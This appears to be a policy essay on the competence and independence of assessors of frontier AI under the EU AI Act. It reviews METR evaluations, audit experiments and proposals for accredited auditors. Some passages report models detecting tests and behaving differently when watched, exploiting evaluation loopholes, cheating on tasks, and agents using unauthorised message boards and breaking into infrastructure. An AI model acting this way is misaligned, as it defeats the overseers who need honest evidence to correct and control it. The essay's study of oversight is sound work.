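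*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tests how errors in METR's estimates of human working time would affect its results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 27-hour horizon, the range would be about 12 to 62 hours. A regulator can therefore be fairly confident that models are improving quickly, but would be unwise to tie a legal duty to a particular number of hours.

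Tests can also overstate what models do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November blog post (Naam, 2026), compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark as a forecast of productivity, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal who can try repeatedly does not need a model that succeeds 80% of the time.

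A more worrying problem for an assessor is that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. The Hugging Face intrusion was an extreme example of exploiting loopholes.

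If a model detects test environments and behaves well in them, 3 million clean results will show only how it behaves when it detects a test. This weakens the statistical argument from test results more than any shortage of tests. A reviewer needs to know how to make tests more realistic and how to look for signs in the model's written reasoning or internal activity that it has detected a test.

Greater access helps an assessor, but it does not always settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which describes itself as a "high-access assessment", examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. This matters for loss of control because models might improve faster than people can check them. Much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic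 were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers cannot easily form their own view because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If these specialists were uncertain after seeing the confidential evidence, a general certifier with a checklist would probably do no better. The result also suggests that a competent assessor should sometimes decline to give a clear answer. Certification leaves little room for that, because the assessor must either issue the certificate or refuse it.

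### Whether certifiers could acquire the skills

There is a reasonable case that existing certifiers are competent to assess high-risk systems. Jacobs and colleagues examined the accreditation standards that apply across the Act's procedures and concluded that the requirements for assessors appear well suited to the Act. The requirements cover knowledge of both products and organisations, which is broadly what a notified body needs to assess a medical device or face-recognition software.

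The fourth premise is still correct about catastrophic risk. Neither Article 31's general demand for competence nor the codes in Annex XIV require a notified body to employ anyone who understands catastrophic risk. But authorities could change how they select notified bodies, more quickly for some risks than for others.

Cybersecurity is probably the easiest field for assessors to enter. Companies have long paid professional testers to break into their systems, and some certification groups run security laboratories. The testers and laboratory staff would need to learn how AI agents work, but they can already recognize a successful attack.

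Biological risk is harder to assess. There are many virologists, but few have also studied how to draw dangerous knowledge out of a language model. Some of the most relevant information about weapons is also classified. Government scientists with security clearance can compare a model's answers with it, but a private certifier normally could not.

Assessors for loss of control are even harder to find, because there is no older profession to recruit from. The research is recent, and a large share of the people who do it work for developers or a few specialist organisations. A course on deceptive behaviour in AI models would not enable a certifier's auditors to find such behaviour in a new model.

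Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a notified body's product reviewers ordinarily need four years of relevant professional experience, including two with the kind of device or technology they will assess. A similar rule for frontier AI would keep out obviously unqualified assessors, but it would be a better test of whether they know the hazards than of whether they know the models. Most of what a virologist learned four years ago is still true, while models' time horizon would grow about a hundredfold in two years if METR's doubling time held.

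An assessor of frontier models therefore has to keep doing research, or at least work closely with people who do. This is unusual for a certification company, whose staff mostly apply methods developed by others. But no single employee would need every skill. The company's auditors could examine a developer's procedures while outside specialists tested the model. The company would still need someone who could recognise a poor test, or it would just be passing on the specialists' opinion under its own name.

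### Who has the skills now

Frontier developers have the greatest concentration of expertise, and they have the computing power to test a model properly. Their testers also see failures that never become public. Even an able outside assessor who starts a few weeks before release will know less about the model than those testers do.

A few non-profits have comparable skills in narrower fields. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and FAR.AI in testing models and their safeguards. METR focuses on loss of control. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists plans to assess that risk across the whole industry, measure the capabilities that could lead to it and find out how well automated systems can monitor AI behaviour.

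These organisations cannot examine every model. METR warns on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its "limited capacity" may delay results for some models and leave others out. A body with a legal duty to assess every frontier model would not have METR's option of skipping a release.

AI may eventually relieve the shortage by helping to design and run evaluations. It already does much of the coding, but the evidence on its judgement is discouraging. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers scored the results and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their judgement could improve within a few months,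 but a regulator would then need to know whether it could trust one AI to assess another.

Among governments, Britain's AI Security Institute has the clearest record of testing frontier models, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work. The EU has the AI Office's safety unit and its contractors, and the Act's scientific panel. According to Uuk, the panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has long studied catastrophic risks, and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës.

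On 16 November the AI Office also briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on recent AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The office is evidently following the right subjects, though that is much easier than testing a model for them.

A certification company that wanted to assess catastrophic risk would have to recruit from these same developers, non-profits and government teams, which would leave them with fewer specialists in the short term. The total number of specialists would grow only as universities and these organisations trained more, and the people best able to train them are already busy testing models.

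## Independence: who pays, who appoints and who controls access

A specialist who understands frontier models can still reach the wrong verdict if the developer pays for it, chooses the evidence or can block its publication. The word "independent" can mean at least four things:

- Financial independence means that the assessor's income does not depend on the result.
- Organisational independence means that the assessor does not belong to the company it assesses, help to design its products or advise it.
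- Informational independence means that the assessor decides what to examine and what to publish.
- Political independence means that no government or other public body with interests of its own can steer the result.

An assessor can be independent in some respects but not in others. METR takes no payment from the developers whose models it evaluates, but it depends on them for access. The AI Office has the legal power to demand access, but it is part of the European Commission, which also pursues industrial and trade policy.

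### What Article 31 secures

The rules for notified bodies are strictest about organisational ties. The current text of *Article 31*, on the AI Act Service Desk, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, its competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI, or represent companies that do. They must also avoid any other activity that might conflict with their independence, particularly consultancy, so a notified body cannot advise a company on how to pass an assessment and then carry out that assessment.

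The ban does not mention sister companies, although some large certifiers belong to groups that also sell advice. A notifying authority could still object, because Article 31 also requires notified bodies to organise themselves in a way that safeguards their impartiality.

The article has no rule on who chooses or pays the notified body. The provider picks one designated for its type of system, signs a contract and pays the fee. A certifier known for strictness may lose customers to one known for speed. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to providers.

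The EU's 2008 template for product laws bars certifiers from tying the pay of managers and assessors to the number of assessments they carry out or to the results. Article 31 leaves this rule out, but many certifiers will have to follow a similar rule anyway because they hold designations under other product laws. Such a rule prevents a firm from paying its staff a bonus for each certificate, but the firm itself still earns more if satisfied customers return.

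The Act makes it harder for providers to shop around for a notified body. It bans them from applying to more than one at the same time, and it requires notified bodies to tell one another when they refuse, suspend or withdraw approval of a quality management system. But a provider can still apply first to the body it expects to be most lenient.

Notified bodies depend less on the provider for access than most evaluators of frontier models do, because Annex VII gives them a legal right to documents, data and, as a last resort, the model. They have much less freedom to publish. Professional secrecy covers everything their staff learn during an assessment, except towards the notifying authorities or where the law requires disclosure, so a notified body that refused to certify a dangerous system could not ordinarily tell the public why.

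Article 31 does little to ensure that notified bodies are politically independent. Each member state appoints and monitors its own notified bodies, and it may want the local certification business to grow or a local manufacturer to get its certificate quickly. Other member states and the Commission can object to an appointment, which provides some protection against unsuitable appointments.

### The Gujarat experiment

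The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons each year and reported to the regulator. The system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed new certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification.

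The sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to this kind of private audit. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the others under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
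| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Unannounced checks of 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

Most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. The old fee was suspiciously low by comparison, and the researchers concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

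Staff from engineering colleges, which did not audit these plants, did the repeat checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the second year, they also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the repeat checks. Across all pollutants, audits showed compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the repeat checks.

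The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. This is good evidence that the rules changed auditors' behaviour rather than just attracting more honest auditors.

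About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants had improved most. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off utilities to nearly a tenth of the plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of the work, and repeat checks achieve little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to find customers.

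### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they needed certification and risked losing it, so accreditation and a valuable reputation may not stop European certifiers from doing the same. The experiment is a strong reason to doubt that organisational rules like those in Article 31 are enough, although it cannot show how large the problem will be in Europe.

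The result applies most directly to assessments that another laboratory can repeat. An engineer can remeasure the error rate of face-recognition software, much as the colleges did with the chimneys.

Two honest experts may disagree about whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen, so a different second opinion does not show that anyone was biased. Paying evaluators to agree with a second opinion could do harm, because it would reward them for guessing what other evaluators would say. Repeat checks would still be useful for the factual parts of an evaluation, such as whether the testers ran the tests they reported and counted the results correctly.

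Random assignment also requires many interchangeable assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks. Adding less qualified firms to the pool would reduce bias but also make the verdicts less informed.

The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator willing to punish the worst plants. More honest evaluations of AI models would probably change developers' behaviour much less if the authorities never acted on them.

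### The PIP breast-implant scandal

The best-known failure of a European notified body involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which made silicone breast implants. EU law put these implants in the highest risk class in 2003. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to assess its quality system. The applicable procedure also required TÜV Rheinland to examine the design documents and check periodically that PIP was following its approved system.

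Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times and announced every visit in advance. During that period it never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the unapproved silicone if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the medical-device directive of the time required.

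In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), case C-219/15, the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But it had a duty to be alert, and if there was evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the notified body's involvement is meant to protect patients, which the German appeal court had denied.

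The Court left national law to determine when a careless notified body must compensate patients. In *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, Verbruggen and van Leeuwen analyse what this meant for the women who had sued TÜV Rheinland in national courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but a French appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

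The judgment contains no finding that the fee influenced TÜV Rheinland, so the scandal does not prove that certifiers go easy on the customers who pay them. The clearer problem was advance notice, since a company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare what they will see. Money may still have played a part. Surprise visits and invoice checks take time and annoy customers, so a certifier that competes for business has a reason to do only what the law requires.

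The legislators responded in the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires notified bodies to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones. The duty to be alert would probably apply to notified bodies under the AI Act, though the Court has not ruled on this. The duty is of limited help against a successful fraud, because it begins only when there is evidence that something is wrong.

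### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

A public authority can lose its informational independence too. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners, but it has long delegated much of the detailed checking to manufacturers' employees. Boeing, for example, pays the employees who check its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself.

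Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know this.

A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that the system of delegation created inherent conflicts of interest. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

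Unlike TÜV Rheinland, the FAA did not depend on fees from a customer that could take its business elsewhere. But it relied on Boeing for much of its knowledge about the aircraft, and Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. A public assessor avoids the conflict of interest over fees but can still depend on the company for information.

The AI Office faces a similar danger because its safety unit is small and mostly receives risk assessments that developers write, based on tests they choose. One advantage it has over the FAA is that no developer's employee approves a model in the Commission's name. But if the office cannot repeat the important tests, it will have to trust many of the developer's results.

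### What developers control when outsiders evaluate their models

The main evaluators of frontier models are less exposed to financial pressure than notified bodies are. According to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free usage. Donations fund its work, according to its page *About METR*.

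Access is the greater constraint. METR lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The three without company involvement covered models that anyone could download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR also occasionally tests closed models after release without the developer's help, but then it cannot study unreleased versions or the company's internal safeguards.

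The terms of access vary from one project to the next, as three of METR's projects in 2026 show.

| Project | What METR received | What the developer could control |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment of four companies, February to March | Their most capable internal models, the models' written reasoning and non-public information | Redactions, and the right to withdraw without any public notice before approving the use of its information |
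| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model, a version without safeguards and its written reasoning | Approval of METR's post before publication |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, August | About 1,300 records of agents' activity and conversations with staff | The agreed scope of the investigation |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of these companies had the right to approve the final report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions. It disputed relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

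The improvement did not extend to the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reported that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

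Some of these restrictions are reasonable. An evaluator might otherwise reveal a trade secret or a method of attack, and few companies would share their most sensitive information without a confidentiality agreement. The restrictions did not prevent METR from reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with the same setup. But readers have to rely on METR's account of how OpenAI used its veto, because nothing public would show that a conclusion had been blocked.

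The Code of Practice requires external evaluators whose conclusions the developer does not control. OpenAI's right to approve what METR published is hard to reconcile with that requirement. The company could reply that it controlled only publication, not METR's conclusions. That distinction may be legally valid, but it does little to reassure the public.

Control over the scope of an investigation can matter more than control over publication. METR carried out the Hugging Face investigation with Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, states that Redwood took no payment from OpenAI. The agreement covered how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated, and almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant.

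OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its infrastructure had continued after 13 July. The investigation did not cover either of these facts, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach or the quality of the company's own inquiry. The investigators could explain how the agents broke in, but not whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to stop them, which a regulator would particularly want to know.

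OpenAI also commented on the draft. METR (2026) acknowledges making corrections and changing the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after this feedback. Corrections from the company that holds the data can make a report more accurate, but an outsider does not know whether the changes of emphasis made it fairer or just more favourable to the company.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on individual employees to explain what the data mean and where to find more. One of METR's main contacts at OpenAI lost his job about a month after the investigation ended.

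On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the intrusion. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

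Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or the intrusion. Wang said the reason she was given was accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruitment and failed to remove it when she asked. The three cases may therefore have had different causes, and OpenAI has not published enough detail for an outsider to decide whose account is right.

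In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving external auditors much less access. They also wrote that the dismissals were making current employees afraid to speak up.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds in all three cases, an employee who reads that a colleague lost his job over how he talked to METR will probably be more careful with the next evaluator. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, but its confidentiality rules also affect what an evaluator finds out.

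An evaluator appointed by the AI Office under Article 92 would be in a stronger position, because the developer could not lawfully refuse the office access to its model. But the article does not guarantee candid conversations with the developer's staff. METR already provides technical assistance to the office, so it may one day help investigate companies whose cooperation it needs for its other research.

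### The AI Office inside the Commission

The AI Office has no financial tie to the developers it supervises, but it is part of the Commission's department for digital policy rather than an independent agency, and the Commission itself imposes the fines. Virkkunen, who is responsible for the office, also has the task of strengthening Europe's technology industry. Some of the office's staff work on promoting the use of AI.

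These roles could distort enforcement. The Commission might be lenient towards Mistral, the most prominent European developer of frontier models, because it wants a European competitor to the American companies, or it might be tougher on American developers for the same reason. There is no public evidence that it has done either. If the AI Office found that Mistral, which came last in the AI Safety Index, had broken the rules, an order against the company would be a convincing sign of even-handedness.

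The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. If it recalled an American model, the United States could respond with tariffs on European cars or steel. The Commission would have to weigh that possibility against the model's safety risks, and it would not need to disclose that a trade dispute had delayed its decision.

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests that such pressure does not always prevent enforcement. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, and then against other large platforms, though it fined none of them in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025. Later that month, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former Commissioner most closely associated with the law,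 from entering the country.

The Commission was therefore willing to fine a prominent American company during a period of trade tension, but it took two years. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that time went on careful legal work and how much on political hesitation. If a case about a frontier model took as long, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the decision.

The EU treaties offer some protection. Commissioners may not take instructions from any government, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission imposes under the AI Act. But the Commission can still put its own trade policy first, and the Court can do little if the Commission never opens a case.

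### Whether the EU should create a separate agency

A separate agency could have its own budget, a director with a fixed term and the right to publish its findings without the Commission's approval. Supporters can point to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1975. Congress split it up largely because the two roles conflicted. The international Convention on Nuclear Safety now requires countries to ensure effective separation of the two.

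Aviation is a less encouraging precedent. In 1996, long before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Congress removed the agency's duty to promote air travel. Separating promotion from regulation did not help the FAA understand MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, and a new AI agency without testers would have the same weakness.

An EU agency would also face a legal obstacle. Since the Meroni judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the EU's institutions can delegate to other bodies. It relaxed this limit in 2014 for powers that the law defines precisely, but deciding to withdraw a model because of an uncertain risk of catastrophe requires wide discretion. The legislators might therefore have to leave the final decision with the Commission.

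The EU already separates scientific assessment from the final decision for medicines. The European Medicines Agency evaluates a new drug and publishes its assessment, and the Commission then decides whether to authorise the drug. If an AI agency worked the same way, the Commission could still refuse to recall a model for political reasons, but it would have to do so despite a published finding that the model was dangerous.

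Opponents also have practical arguments. The AI Act took more than three years to become law, and an agency might take as long to set up. It would need its own managers, lawyers and administrators, and would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the AI Office. A large developer or a foreign government might also find a small agency easier to intimidate than the Commission, which has litigated with powerful companies for decades. Member states usually sit on the boards of EU agencies, so some political influence would remain.

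The case for separating the scientific assessment from the political decision is stronger than the case for moving every power to a new body. The Commission is well equipped to defend a fine in court, but its wider interests give outsiders a reason to distrust it when it says nothing about a model's risks. But a new agency would come too late to help with the models of the next two or three years.

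### Movement of staff between regulators and developers

An official who hopes to work for a developer may avoid offending it. This risk is unusually high in this field because developers pay far more than the Commission and are among the few employers that need the same skills. The AI Office's temporary contracts increase the risk, because even officials who want to stay have to think about their next job.

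A regulator takes similar risks when it hires from developers. A former employee may still have friends at the company, own shares in it or accept its assumptions about which dangers are realistic. But they may also know where the company keeps its test results and which claims in a Model Report need closer checking. A regulator that refused to hire anyone from industry would lose much of the expertise it most needs.

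EU staff rules partly address this problem. For two years after leaving, officials must tell their former institution about any new job. If the job is related to their last three years of work there and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid the move or attach conditions. Using this power strictly would protect the AI Office's independence, but it could deter specialists from joining, since most of the jobs they are qualified for would be related to their work at the Office.

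The people who design these institutions can also go on to work for AI companies. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded Britain's AI Security Institute, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, two years after the institute began work. He said he would give his pay to charity, and nothing suggests that the prospect of these jobs affected his decisions in government. Rules for officials would not have covered him because he was a politician.

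## Proposals for competent and independent assessors

Stricter rules for departing staff would not add testers to the AI Office or give notified bodies expertise in pathogens. Reformers have proposed five main ways to improve assessment: wider use of notified bodies, a stronger public evaluator, accredited private auditors, licensed verifiers that compete for business, and approval before release.

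### Notified bodies for frontier models

BSI wants notified bodies to do the technical work of assessing general-purpose models. A developer would hire and pay one before release, as the maker of a medical device does. New designation codes could separate biological risk from cyber offence, so that a body assessed only the risks its staff understood. The body's auditors would work in a team with outside specialists, who would need much better access to the model than Annex VII gives.

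The EU's Medical Device Regulation offers a precedent for such joint teams. Before certifying some high-risk implants, a notified body must submit its assessment of the clinical evidence to a panel of experts appointed by the Commission. If the panel gives an opinion that the notified body does not follow, the body must explain why. The AI Act's scientific panel could review biology tests in the same way.

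The regulation also sets stricter checks on the assessors. Experts from the Commission and other member states help to examine each applicant, whereas under the AI Act one country's authority examines the applicant and the other countries can object afterwards.

A notified body that found the risk too high would refuse the certificate. If the certificate were compulsory, a private company would in effect decide whether the model could enter the EU market, although the developer could appeal.

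Critics can object that a certificate would create false confidence. Buyers and politicians might think that a respected firm had settled a question on which specialists disagree. The certificate could state which tests the firm ran and what remained uncertain, but most buyers would probably notice only that the model had a certificate.

The joint team would also draw on the same few specialists who test models now, and the developer would have to pay the certifier as well. Certifiers would mainly contribute skill in auditing procedures, and a developer can use that skill without getting a certificate.

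### A stronger public evaluator

A larger AI Office, or a separate EU agency, could test models with its own staff and secret tests. Article 92 already lets the Commission demand access to models, so the testing would not depend on developers' goodwill. If the tests revealed too much risk, the Commission could order the developer to reduce it or withdraw the model.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues drew on audit regimes in nine industries to consider who should examine advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, because the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private firms under public oversight would do most audits of governance and security, and most tests that only query a model from outside. They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the EU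 might need hundreds of public employees for this work; the AI Office's safety unit had 38 employees in July.

The EU budget would normally fund the evaluator, but developers could contribute through a levy. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges very large platforms a supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The same formula would raise nothing from a developer that makes a loss, so a levy on turnover or computing power would work better for AI. The evaluator's income would not depend on pleasing any one company.

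It is less obvious who would judge the evaluator. The European Court of Auditors can examine its spending and the Court of Justice can annul its decisions, but neither could tell whether it had tested a model well. The scientific panel could repeat a sample of the evaluator's tests, or Britain's AI Security Institute could test the same model separately and compare results.

The main doubts are about hiring and politics. Britain solved much of the hiring problem with higher pay and fewer nationality rules. The evaluator could reduce the political risk by publishing its findings before the Commission decides how to respond.

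In May 2026 the United States announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate their new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). These built on agreements made during Joe Biden's presidency. Because they depend on the companies' consent, they give US officials less power than Article 92 gives officials in the EU.

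### Accredited private auditors and levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for private auditing comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and the certification company UL Solutions.

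The auditors would examine the whole company, not just one model. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor reaches a correct conclusion about one part of a company and readers assume it applies to the whole. In the case of the Hugging Face intrusion, an auditor could have found that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused dangerous requests, yet missed both the unreleased model and the faulty test environment.

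Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor may see | Estimated cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, its written reasoning and some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
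| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Key systems with all safeguards removed, safety documents, computing records and staff | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision the auditor wants to examine | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception and compromised hardware |
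| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of facilities | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model in use was the one the auditor had examined. That would address one of the AI Office's main problems, its reliance on results it may be unable to reproduce.

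The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January its contributors thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026. They were less sure about the two highest levels, but thought these might be ready during 2027 if large investments began soon. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and governments might one day use it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

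The plan's weakest part is how auditors are paid. It requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above. At AAL-2, the auditor has to disclose its terms, avoid relying too heavily on one client and observe a waiting period when staff move between auditing and industry. Certified auditors in the Gujarat experiment filed false reports despite similar rules, so it would be safer to pay auditors from a common fund at the lower levels too. Yearly AAL-2 audits of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would cost at least $9 million in total, which these companies could easily afford.

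Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. In 2023 it found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected. It picks many audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates how common deficiencies are across the profession. But all these firms were registered and regulated, so accreditation alone would be a poor guarantee of quality for AI auditors too.

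After a bad finding, the auditor would give its full report to the company's executives and board and, in some cases, to a regulator. The public would get a summary. The company could fix the problem before publication, which is good for safety but may give outsiders too favourable an impression of how the company normally behaves. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw a negative conclusion. These steps would stop a release only if a regulator, an insurer or a major customer acted on the report.

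Developers have a serious objection to giving outsiders this much access. An auditor's laptop could become the easiest place to steal a model from, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry secrets from one to another. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or use protected computers that hide their tests from the company and the model from them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried the second method, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Public testers would need the same precautions.

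### What American governments now require

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is the most prominent test of private auditing so far. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

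On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by the end of the month, according to the White House, quoted in the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. The companies will aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

The AI labs' promise to hire auditors is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord also does not define a qualified auditor, set a test of independence or include a rule on conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore keep the promise with audits of very different quality. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would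 benefit from stricter qualifications, but her criticism is sound, because a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them.

The auditors will report to the board committee, not to the government or the public. This is better than reporting to the managers whose work they examine, but the directors also have a duty to the company's shareholders. Meta, which did not sign the EU's Code of Practice, has now agreed to hire an outside auditor in the United States on these looser terms.

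State laws vary more than their common descriptions suggest.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check on developers |
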